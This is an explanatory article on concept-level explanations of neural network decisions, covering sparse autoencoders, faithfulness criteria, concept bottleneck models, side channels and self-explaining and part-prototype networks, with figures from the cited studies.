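# Concept-level explanations of neural network decisions: building them in, tracing them to the output and testing them

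## Concepts, logits and what a faithful explanation must get right

A concept-level explanation of a neural network's decision lists the recognisable concepts, such as "wheel" or "yellow", that led the network to its output, and gives a number for how much each one contributed. Such explanations are part of interpretability research, the area of machine learning that studies how networks produce their outputs. Ordinary training does nothing to make the internal quantities a network learns match concepts people have words for. Some researchers therefore design networks that compute their outputs from a set of concepts, while others search the internal quantities of an already trained network for concepts.

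*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao et al., 2025) presents an image classifier that explains its decisions using concepts. For one photograph it labels "school bus", the explanation attributes 4.3% of the school-bus score to a "yellow" concept. The explanation also includes a "wheel" concept, and the network uses both concepts for other classes as well. To rely on the 4.3% figure, a reader needs to know what it is a percentage of, what "yellow" refers to inside the network, and what would make the figure wrong.

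### Layers, activations and logits

The photograph enters the classifier as a grid of pixel values and passes through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for one input. Intermediate layers usually keep a rough map of the image, with a vector (an ordered list of numbers) at each position of a coarse grid.

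The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 1,000 logits, and a final step converts them into probabilities that sum to one. Language models end the same way, with one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. Logits suit explanation better than probabilities because a change in the logit for "minivan" also changes the probability of "school bus".

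Neurons, the individual entries of an activation vector, commonly respond to several unrelated things. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons for this. The first is the choice of coordinates. If a layer has two neurons, one for wheels and one for yellow, rotating its activation space by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both. The directions for "wheel" and "yellow" are still at right angles, and rotating back recovers them without loss. The second reason is that a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

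For both reasons, interpretability work usually looks for directions rather than neurons. The assumption behind it, the linear representation hypothesis, is that an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum:

activation ≈ (strength of "wheel") × (wheel direction) + (strength of "yellow") × (yellow direction) + …

When feature directions overlap, the features' strengths are harder to recover. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, projecting onto either of the other two directions gives minus one half of its strength. ReLU sets these negative values to zero, so the recovery is exact. If all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. Recovery therefore depends on few features being active at once.

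### What a heat map leaves out

Many explanations of image classifiers describe pixels rather than directions. An attribution method scores each pixel for its importance to one logit and displays the scores as a heat map. For the school bus, the map might highlight the area around the front wheel. The network might have detected a round shape, a dark patch, black rubber against yellow paint, or some mixture of these, and the map would look the same in every case.

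Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show the problem on a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The heat map highlights the bird's head, above all the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether colour or shape drove the prediction, or how much the head counted relative to the plumage. They also found that the maps for their bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. When they split the importance by internal channel, the most relevant feature for the Northern Flicker prediction was the dotted texture of the plumage, which would be hard to guess from a map centred on the head.

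### Concepts as variables with descriptions

The company Guide Labs describes its concept-based language model Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). The report defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, such as an activation or a direction, paired with a description for people. In Steerling-8B, the description consists of a short label, a one-sentence definition and a set of characteristic words. The variable's value on a particular input, called the concept activation, measures how strongly the concept is present.

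Madsen and colleagues' definition of a concept requires the variable to take part in producing the output. For comparing methods, it is more practical to count any internal variable with a description as a concept and leave its role in the output to be established. Under either definition, an explanation can be wrong in two separate ways. The number attached to "yellow" may be inaccurate for the variable, and the word "yellow" may misdescribe it.

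### The sparse autoencoder

In a toy model the researcher knows the feature directions. In a trained classifier they are unknown, and the usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use this form at OpenAI:

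z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector, with d entries, and b is a learned offset. The encoder E turns x − b into n numbers, where n is usually far larger than d. The TopK step keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, which gives the concept activations z. The matrix D is the dictionary, and each of its n columns is a direction in the original activation space. The decoder multiplies each column by its entry in z, then adds the results and b to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, D and b to reduce the reconstruction error, the squared length of x − x̂. An older version keeps every positive value and penalises their sum to limit the number of active entries, but the penalty also shrinks the remaining activations towards zero. TopK avoids this shrinkage and lets the researcher choose k directly.

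Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train autoencoders of this type on their image classifier, without the offset, with 8,192 or 16,384 dictionary entries and a k of 8, 16 or 32 in most runs. At most a few dozen of these entries therefore describe each grid position on the school bus. The entries have no names, so a person or an automatic labelling method has to look at the images that activate an entry most strongly and notice, for example, that they all contain wheels.

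The error x − x̂ deserves as much attention as the dictionary, because the network may need what the dictionary drops. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4's activations, then ran GPT-4 with the reconstructions in place of the originals. The autoencoder scored 98.2% on the usual measure, which compares the resulting damage with the damage from zeroing the layer. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeroing does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction looks good beside it. They prefer to express the damage in terms of pretraining compute. With the reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. A low error alone doesn't show that a dictionary is interpretable. They point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by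 giving each its own entry, but it would have no structure worth interpreting.

### From input to concept, and from concept to logit

Explaining a school-bus prediction in terms of "wheel" and "yellow" requires tracing two links. The link from input to concept shows which pixels activated "wheel", and the link from concept to logit shows how much "wheel" contributed to the school-bus score. In the classifier of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, pixel contributions sum to each concept activation, and concept contributions sum to each logit.

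The links can fail independently. Many methods locate a concept by enlarging the coarse activation grid to the size of the photograph, but a single grid position deep in the network can depend on pixels well outside its own square. Such a method could therefore highlight the wrong part of the bus and still correctly measure how "wheel" affected the logit. A perfect map of the pixels behind "wheel" would not show whether any later layer used the concept.

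An explanation is built-in, or inherent, if the network computes its logits from the concepts. It is post-hoc if someone reads the concepts off a network that computes its logits without them. The order of training is a poor guide to which kind an explanation is. Madsen and colleagues class SAE features as post-hoc because the autoencoder learns from a frozen model. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also train their autoencoder on a frozen classifier, but they then feed the reconstruction x̂ to the upper layers in place of x. The resulting network's logits depend only on the concept activations, so its explanations are built-in. If they had left the upper layers connected to x and used the autoencoder only to observe, the same dictionary would have given post-hoc explanations.

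The insertion changes the network, so the built-in explanation describes the altered classifier and holds only approximately for the original. In their experiments, ImageNet accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, which is a modest drop. By Gao and colleagues' figures, the difference between GPT-4 running on its reconstructions and the original GPT-4 would be too large to ignore.

### Faithfulness

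Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, informally call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose heat map highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and make better decisions, even though none of the maps would show how the classifier reached its predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor users' success at a task can measure faithfulness, and that a model labelled "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any other. Researchers once gave that label to attention weights, the internal numbers many language models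 use to combine words, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness.

They also ask for faithfulness to be measured by degree. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong, and every method would fail a yes-or-no standard. It is more useful to know how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs.

Their definition does not explain what a "reasoning process" is. Madsen and colleagues replace it with five conditions that a researcher can check. Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B to meet these conditions, so the list does not come from a neutral party, but it distinguishes errors that would otherwise all be called "unfaithful". The school bus example shows how an explanation can fail each condition.

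- Nativeness: the concept's variable takes part in the computation that produces the logit. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier, known as a probe, to detect wheels from the activations, and it succeeds nearly every time. The upper layers may still disregard that information and pick out buses by colour alone.
- Agreement: the concept's score predicts how far an edit will move the logit, before anyone runs the edited network. The gap between the predicted and the observed change must stay within a stated tolerance. If "wheel" has a score of 2 in a logit of 10, and removing it lowers the logit by 0.3, the score has failed at any reasonable tolerance.
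- Validity: the edit is of a kind that training prepared the network for. Someone who sets "yellow" to ten times its highest value on any training image may see the school-bus logit go anywhere, and learns only how the network behaves in a state it never normally enters. Madsen and colleagues keep concept edits within the range of observed activations. For edits to the input, they train the model on text with masked positions, so that a missing word is a familiar event.
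- Interpretation: the description fits the variable. The variable with the label "yellow" might also respond to flashing warning lights, or to the suburban streets where school buses stop. Its score could predict every edit correctly under the wrong name. Leakage, where an activation carries information beyond what the name covers, is a failure of this condition.
- Coverage: the concepts account for at least a stated fraction of the output, and the explanation includes the residual, the part that no concept accounts for. "Wheel" and "yellow" might together explain 1 point of a 10-point logit, correctly, while the other 9 sit in the residual.

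Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity as causal faithfulness, and interpretation and coverage as semantic faithfulness. They reserve the unqualified word "faithful" for agreement and validity, so two papers that both report "faithful" concepts may have tested different things. The researcher sets the tolerance, the permitted edits and the required fraction. If the researcher reports these settings, faithfulness can be judged by degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted.

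Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a related scale. The lowest level requires only that some decoder can extract the feature from the activations. The next three levels require recovery of the direction itself, a reconstruction that preserves the network's behaviour, and an edit that changes the behaviour through the claimed route. The top level requires an account that predicts the outcome of interventions it was not fitted to. A successful probe for wheels belongs near the bottom and a good SAE reconstruction around the middle, and neither establishes agreement.

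### Adding up is a separate property

Many methods advertise that their contributions sum to the logit. Madsen and colleagues write this as

logit = sum of the concept contributions + residual

and an explanation that satisfies the equation is an exact decomposition. It can still fail any of the five conditions. The sum comes out right if the residual holds nine tenths of the logit, a case that Madsen and colleagues call "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". It comes out right if every concept has the wrong name. With a little ingenuity one can even divide a logit exactly among variables that played no part in producing it.

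Agreement is the condition people most easily confuse with adding up, but scores can meet one without the other. Suppose the school-bus logit equals 10 × wheel × yellow, and both activations are 1. An even split gives each concept a score of 5, and the scores add up to 10. But removing "wheel" lowers the logit by 10, to zero, which is twice its score. Scores of 10 and 10 would match the effect of removing either concept alone, but they add up to 20. No pair of scores can meet both conditions here, because the two concepts affect the logit only in combination.

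Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind for input features. They consider methods whose scores sum to the difference between the output and its average over a set of baseline inputs, and which score each feature separately when the features do not interact. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, no test that uses only these scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about whether raising a feature will raise or lower the output. This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on eight standard datasets. The theorem does not apply directly to concepts, because concept methods need not use a baseline. But the layers above a concept compute a function of the concept activations, and the product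 example shows that the same problem can arise when that function is nonlinear.

In a linear model, where fixed weights connect the concept activations directly to the logit, each concept's contribution is its activation times its weight. These contributions add up to the logit, apart from any bias term, and each one also equals the drop in the logit when that concept's activation is set to zero and the others are held fixed. With nonlinear layers in between, Bilodeau and colleagues' advice for input features also applies to concepts, which is to make the edit, run the network again and measure the effect.

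## Building a layer of named concepts into the network

A concept bottleneck model is a network in which every route from the input to the output passes through a layer of named concepts. Its concept encoder turns the input into concept activations, one for each concept on a list that people usually draw up in advance. Its label predictor then computes the logits from these activations alone.

Researchers built models of this kind for faces and animals as early as 2009, but end-to-end networks soon overtook them in accuracy. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) returned to the idea with a method that works for almost any network. They resize one layer to have one neuron per concept and add a training loss that pulls each neuron towards its concept's label.

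### Labels and losses

Koh and colleagues chose two tasks for which practitioners already used named concepts. The first is grading osteoarthritis on 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had judged each knee on ten features that they also use to assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second is telling apart 200 bird species in CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape.

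The bird labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues set each attribute's label by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. The vote removes errors, but it also makes the concept labels depend on the species alone. An encoder can then score perfectly on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak.

Each training example consists of an input x, its concept labels c and the correct answer y. With g for the encoder, f for the label predictor and ĉ = g(x) for the concept activations, the two losses are:

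concept loss = L_C(ĉ₁, c₁) + L_C(ĉ₂, c₂) + … (one term per concept)

task loss = L_Y(f(ĉ), y)

For yes-or-no concepts and classes, L is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. When a wheel is present, the loss is 0.11 if the encoder gives "wheel" a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. For the knees, Koh and colleagues treated the grade and the ten features as numbers and used squared error.

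### Independent, sequential and joint training

Independent training fits the two parts separately. The encoder learns from the concept loss, and the label predictor learns to map the true concept labels to the answer. The label predictor doesn't receive the encoder's imperfect activations until test time.

In sequential training, the encoder learns first and in the same way. The label predictor then learns from the frozen encoder's outputs, so it can adjust to the encoder's habitual mistakes. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising

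task loss + λ × concept loss

where the developer chooses λ. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer has no particular meaning. A very large λ gives much the same result as sequential training.

Koh and colleagues compared all three with a standard network trained without concepts. For the knees, errors are root mean square errors on a grade from 0 to 3. The standard network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from linear probes.

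| Training | Knee grade error | Bird species error | Knee concept error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 | 9.3% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the bird task, joint training came within 2.4 percentage points of the standard network, while the other two schemes fell more than six points short. The joint model has an advantage here because the task loss can reshape the concept activations to help identify the species, but this also allows leakage.

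Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives the best task accuracy, independent training gives the best concept accuracy, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. The last judgement is too harsh. Sequential training uses the same encoder as independent training, so its concept accuracy should be the same, and on the knee data it tied with joint training for the lowest grade error. Independent training has a separate advantage when users correct the concepts.

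### From concept activations to the logit

Suppose a linear label predictor computes the school-bus logit from three concepts.

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Cargo bed | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Wheel | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 |
| Logit | | | 1.9 |

Each contribution is the activation times the weight, as in any linear model. A user sees that the vehicle in the photograph has a cargo bed and corrects that activation from 0.2 to 1. The concept's contribution changes from −0.3 to −1.5, so the logit falls by 1.2, to 0.7. The user could have calculated this from the table without running the model, because the change in the logit is the weight times the change in activation, −1.5 × 0.8. This label predictor meets agreement, one of the five conditions of Madsen and colleagues, with a tolerance of zero. The bias is the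 only part of the logit that does not come from a concept.

Whether the prediction changes also depends on the other classes, because the same correction moves the logit for "truck" by that class's own weight. Explaining why the model chose "school bus" over "truck" requires subtracting each concept's contribution to "truck" from its contribution to "school bus". A concept with the same weight for both classes cancels out, however large its contribution to each.

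The explanation is exact only from the concept layer onward. The table doesn't show why "cargo bed" received 0.2. In Koh and colleagues' models, the encoder that produces the concept scores is a standard deep image network (ResNet-18 for the knees and Inception-v3 for the birds), and it is as opaque as any other. None of the designs in the rest of this section explains how the encoder arrives at its scores.

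The trace also depends on the label predictor being linear. Koh and colleagues used a linear predictor for the bird data but a small three-layer network for the knee data. That network has no single weight for "bone spur", and the effect of one concept can depend on the others, as in the product example of the previous section. A user can still change an activation and recompute the grade, but can't look up the result in a table beforehand.

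Moreau and colleagues use a label predictor between these two. For each concept and class it learns a curve φ, and it adds up the heights of the curves:

logit = s × (φ₁(ĉ₁) + φ₂(ĉ₂) + …)

with a learned scale s. Contributions still add up exactly, and the effect of an edit is s times the change in height along one curve. A curve need not pass through zero, however, so a concept's contribution can differ from the effect of setting its activation to zero.

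### Interventions by users

Changing "cargo bed" to 1 is an intervention. Koh and colleagues imagined a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray, corrects that one concept and lets the model recompute the grade. Interventions suit tasks where a person can judge the concepts more easily than the answer. For example, many people can see the colour of a wing without knowing the species.

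They simulated such a user by replacing predicted concepts with the labelled values. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected related attributes together, so that one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept, and skipped parts that were not visible. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups, partly because they picked the groups at random. The simulated experts never made mistakes, so these results are optimistic.

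The bird model's label predictor takes raw concept scores as input. These have no fixed upper limit, so there is no obvious number for "true". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "true" and the 5th for "false", which at least keeps the edited scores within the normal range. A version that used probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its error without corrections was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the version using raw scores.

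The training method also affected how much corrections helped. The independent model benefited most from a full set of corrections, since its label predictor was trained on true concept values. A joint model for the knee task with λ set to only 0.01 got slightly worse when its concepts were corrected. On the same task, a linear label predictor gained less from corrections than the three-layer network, although the two were similarly accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this difference. It comes from a single task, but it suggests that the label predictor that is easiest to trace may not be the one that gains most from a user's corrections.

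An intervention shows how the model uses a concept but doesn't establish cause and effect in the patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Lowering the "swelling" activation could then lower the predicted grade, even though treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that a radiologist can also use interventions to give the model a hint, such as the presence of bone spurs, before it has made any mistake. The paper treats "intervenability", meaning that accuracy rises as users supply more true concepts, as a test of whether the model uses its concepts properly. Accuracy without corrections is a poor guide to intervenability. Moreau and colleagues built a jointly trained bottleneck for news articles with photographs that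 classified 98.1% correctly, against 98.5% for the same network without a bottleneck, but they warn that correcting a concept can make a prediction worse if the model was relying on leaked information.

### Doing without concept labels

Labelling 112 attributes on 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million yes-or-no judgements, and few datasets come with them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid most of this work by starting from a finished network. They freeze it, remove its final layer and use its last activation vector a. For each concept they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it, which can come from a different dataset, and fit a linear boundary between the two groups. The vector v at right angles to the boundary represents the concept. The concept activation is then

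ĉ = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

which measures how far a extends in the direction of v. Finally, they train a sparse linear label predictor, one with many weights at zero, on these activations.

If no labelled images exist, the concept vector v comes from CLIP, a model trained to place images and their captions close together in one space. The vector for "stripes" is CLIP's encoding of the word. This method requires CLIP's own image encoder as the frozen network, and it works less well for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

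The loss of accuracy varied widely. On one skin-lesion dataset, a model using only eight concepts scored 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. A score of 1 means that every malignant lesion ranks above every benign one. On a second skin dataset, the score fell from 0.821 to 0.736, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the model as matching the original there too. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%, or to 60.0% with CLIP's concept vectors.

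Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the concept list too. They asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. From the answers they removed long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name and concepts that CLIP did not find in the training images. They trained a linear projection from the frozen network's features so that each concept neuron responded to the images that CLIP matched with the concept's text. They dropped neurons whose responses did not match CLIP's closely enough. Because CLIP is used only to choose and train the concept neurons, the frozen network can be of any type.

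Their ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, against 76.1% for the original network. Some of that loss came from limiting the label predictor to between 25 and 35 nonzero weights per class. The original network reached 74.4% with an equally sparse final layer.

In one example, Oikarinen and colleagues intervened on this model after it labelled a photograph of a strainer as a "poke bonnet", with an activation of 2.70 for "a hat". Setting that activation to zero corrected the label. They rescale every concept to average zero over the training images, so zero represents an average hat signal, not the absence of a hat. They also made permanent corrections by editing the label predictor's weights. Changing ten of its 4.5 million weights corrected 38 validation predictions but made 17 others wrong.

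CLIP's scores can be wrong about what is in an image, and GPT-3's lists included things an image cannot show, such as "loud music". *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) therefore checks the candidate concepts with an object detector that accepts free text. The detector searches each training image for the candidates for that image's class, and every sufficiently confident detection becomes a positive label. The method removes concepts that the detector never finds, then trains the encoder on these labels with the ordinary concept loss.

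### Limiting the number of concepts

An exact trace with 30 terms is still hard to read, and many explanations display only the five largest. In three models that Srivastava and colleagues tested on the bird photographs, a list of five concepts omitted much of what determined the answer. When they deleted all but the five largest weights for each species, 49% of the predictions changed in the label-free model, and 81% and 98% changed in two other bottleneck models without a limit on the number of concepts.

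They propose to train with the limit in place and to report it as the number of effective concepts:

NEC = nonzero weights in the label predictor / number of classes

Their own model, trained with an NEC of 5, changed 0.12% of its predictions in the same test. Limiting the NEC also matters because a label predictor with access to enough concepts can reach high accuracy even if the concepts are random directions. With an NEC of 5 and the same frozen network, VLG-CBM reached 73.2% on ImageNet and the label-free model 60.3%. This limit puts the label-free model at a slight disadvantage, because Oikarinen and colleagues designed it for about 30 concepts per class. Averaged over limits from 5 to 30, the gap is smaller, with VLG-CBM at 74.0% and the label-free model at 67.9%.

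### Why these "post-hoc" bottlenecks have a built-in trace

The "post-hoc" in these models' name refers to when the bottleneck is added. Once the new label predictor is in place, the model computes its logits from the concept activations alone, so the explanation is built in.

The explanation describes the altered classifier rather than the original, as with the autoencoder that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues inserted. The bottleneck lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 18 points, so the two classifiers must disagree on at least 18% of its test images.

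An exact trace also doesn't guarantee that the concepts are named correctly. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify two problems with borrowed labels. Concept vectors learned from one set of photographs may not fit another set that looks different, and a labelling model may make consistent mistakes, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) keeps the concepts closer to the network by reversing the usual order. It first extracts concepts from the network's representation, then uses a multimodal language model to describe and score them. It rebuilds each image's vector from a few of these concepts and passes the result to a linear layer, so the logit still splits exactly among them.

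### Concept embeddings for incomplete lists

A bottleneck can only be as accurate as its concepts allow. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales. A list of concepts is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image contains no further information about the answer. Real lists are rarely complete, and the remaining accuracy gap in label-free models suggests that automatically generated lists are incomplete too. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments on the bird data, missing concepts did more harm under independent training than under schemes that allow leakage.

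One remedy is to give each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace the single activation with a vector, or embedding. For each concept the encoder computes one vector c⁺ for "present", another vector c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

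for every concept. To intervene, a user sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make such corrections at random, each with a probability of 25%, so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

With a linear label predictor, the logit still divides exactly among the concepts. If w holds the weights for one concept's vector, that concept contributes p × (w · c⁺) + (1 − p) × (w · c⁻). But both c⁺ and c⁻ depend on the image. Suppose p is 0.1 for "cargo bed" in two photographs. In the first, w · c⁺ is 3 and w · c⁻ is −1, so correcting p to 1 raises the logit by 3.6. In the second, w · c⁺ is 1 and w · c⁻ is still −1, so the same correction raises it by 1.8. A user who sees only the probabilities can't tell these cases apart. Each contribution is exact, but it comes from a vector of, say, 16 numbers, and the concept's name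 describes only part of the information in that vector.

The extra room improves accuracy. On a face dataset with only six concepts for 256 classes, the concept embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network trained without concepts. It also tolerated a few wrong corrections better than ordinary bottlenecks. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the wrong vector carries useful information about the class, which helps accuracy but is also a sign of leakage. *V-CEM* (2025) reports that concept embedding models and black-box networks were similarly accurate on data like the training data. On noisier data, concept embedding models responded less to corrections than the variant the paper proposes.

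### Side channels around the bottleneck

The other remedy is a side channel, a route from the input to the label predictor that bypasses the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add one to their post-hoc bottleneck. After training the concept part, they fix it and fit a second linear predictor r on the frozen network's activation vector a to make up for the remaining errors:

logit = concept contributions + bias + r(a)

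On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original 70.1%. The decomposition remains exact if the explanation reports r(a) as a residual, and changing a concept's activation still changes the logit by the concept's weight times the change in activation. However, the named concepts account for less of the logit, because r(a) can be large and has no description.

Interventions also become less effective, for a reason Koh and colleagues had already given. If a user corrects "cargo bed", the side channel still receives the original image and may still contain the evidence that misled the encoder. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the residual on datasets where corrections had worked poorly in plain post-hoc bottlenecks.

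In this 2024 paper, the residual improved accuracy slightly and did not significantly change how steeply performance rose with corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found a similar pattern in bottlenecks with extra neurons that had no concept labels. Those models were accurate, but correcting their concepts made little difference.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They run the model once as usual and once with the side channel's value replaced by one that doesn't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree. With 1,000 test inputs, the true score is within about 4.3 percentage points of the measured one at 95% confidence, according to the inequality they use. Their worked example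 gives a margin of two points, which is too small. They report that existing models trained only for accuracy depend heavily on their side channels, and that penalizing disagreement between the two runs reduces this dependence.

They also classify concept embedding models as side-channel models, whereas Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that all information in their model flows through the concepts. Both descriptions fit the architecture, because every number that reaches the label predictor belongs to some concept's vector, but the concept probabilities alone don't determine the logit.

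A model may still need a side channel even when its concept list is complete. Debot and Marra consider a task with two yes-or-no concepts where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is present. In a label predictor that adds one term per concept, the logits for the two "exactly one" cases have the same sum as the logits for "both" and "neither". The first two therefore can't both be positive while the other two are both negative, so no choice of weights or curves solves the task. The designer has to add a concept for the combination, use a label predictor whose output doesn't split exactly into one contribution per concept, or let the side channel supply the answer.

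## Tracing learned concepts to the output through a nonlinear network

A label predictor that gives each concept a fixed weight cannot recognise that exactly one of two concepts is present, but one whose weights change with the input can. For example, both weights could be 1 when only one concept is present and −1 when both are, with a bias of −0.5. With activations of 0 or 1, the logit is then 0.5 for either concept alone, −2.5 for both and −0.5 for neither, so a positive logit means "exactly one". The logit is still a sum of activations times weights, plus a bias, so it still splits exactly into contributions.

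Input-dependent weights make it possible to trace concepts through a deep nonlinear network. The networks in this section also learn their own concepts without a list or labels supplied in advance, so someone has to work out afterwards what each concept stands for.

### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression. People can read a linear regression, they argued, because its inputs are measured quantities, each weight has a sign and a size, and the terms add up without mixing. They kept the sum, but replaced the inputs with learned concepts and the fixed weights with the output of a network:

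logit = θ₁(x) × h₁(x) + θ₂(x) × h₂(x) + …

The concept encoder h turns the input x into concept activations. A second network, θ, receives the same input and produces a weight for each concept.

Without further constraints, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write, a model of this form is no more interpretable than any other deep network. For example, an opaque classifier with logit F(x) can be written in this form using any k concepts whose activations hᵢ(x) are never zero. Setting θᵢ(x) to F(x) / (k × hᵢ(x)) gives every concept a contribution of F(x)/k. The contributions add up to the logit on every input, although F never used the concepts.

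Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore train the weights to behave like weights. In a linear model, a concept's weight is the derivative of the logit with respect to its activation. They want θ(x) to approximate this derivative but find that hard to enforce directly, so they use the chain rule. If J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the concept activations with respect to the inputs, then θ(x) should satisfy

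∇ₓ logit ≈ θ(x)ᵀ J(x)

and the length of the difference between the two sides becomes a penalty in the training loss. A developer chooses how heavily to weight the penalty against accuracy.

The concepts come from an autoencoder that learns at the same time. A reconstruction loss makes the activations keep enough information to rebuild the input, and a sparsity constraint discourages overlapping concepts. People interpret each concept from the training examples that activate it most. In a model of handwritten digits with a few concepts, one concept responded mostly to the diagonal strokes of sevens and another to stylised twos.

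Because the stability condition is a penalty, the trained model satisfies it only approximately. The quantitative tests were small by current standards, covering handwritten digits, tabular benchmarks and criminal-risk scores. The concept encoder is a deep network, so the explanation doesn't divide a concept's activation among the pixels.

### Part-prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) tied each concept to part of a real photograph. Their part-prototype network, ProtoPNet, classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts of training images. It needs only image-level labels, and they report that it is about as accurate as a similar network without prototypes. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a bird that ProtoPNet labels a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars resemble those of clay-colored sparrows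 in the training set.

*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network whose convolutional layers turn a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors. A prototype is a learned vector of the same length. For each prototype, the network measures the squared distance to every vector in the grid and converts it into a similarity score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how the method visualizes each prototype with the nearest patch from the training images. For a new image, the last layer multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

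According to *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), two extra losses shape the prototypes. A clustering loss makes sure every training image has a part close to at least one prototype, and a separation loss keeps images away from the prototypes of other classes.

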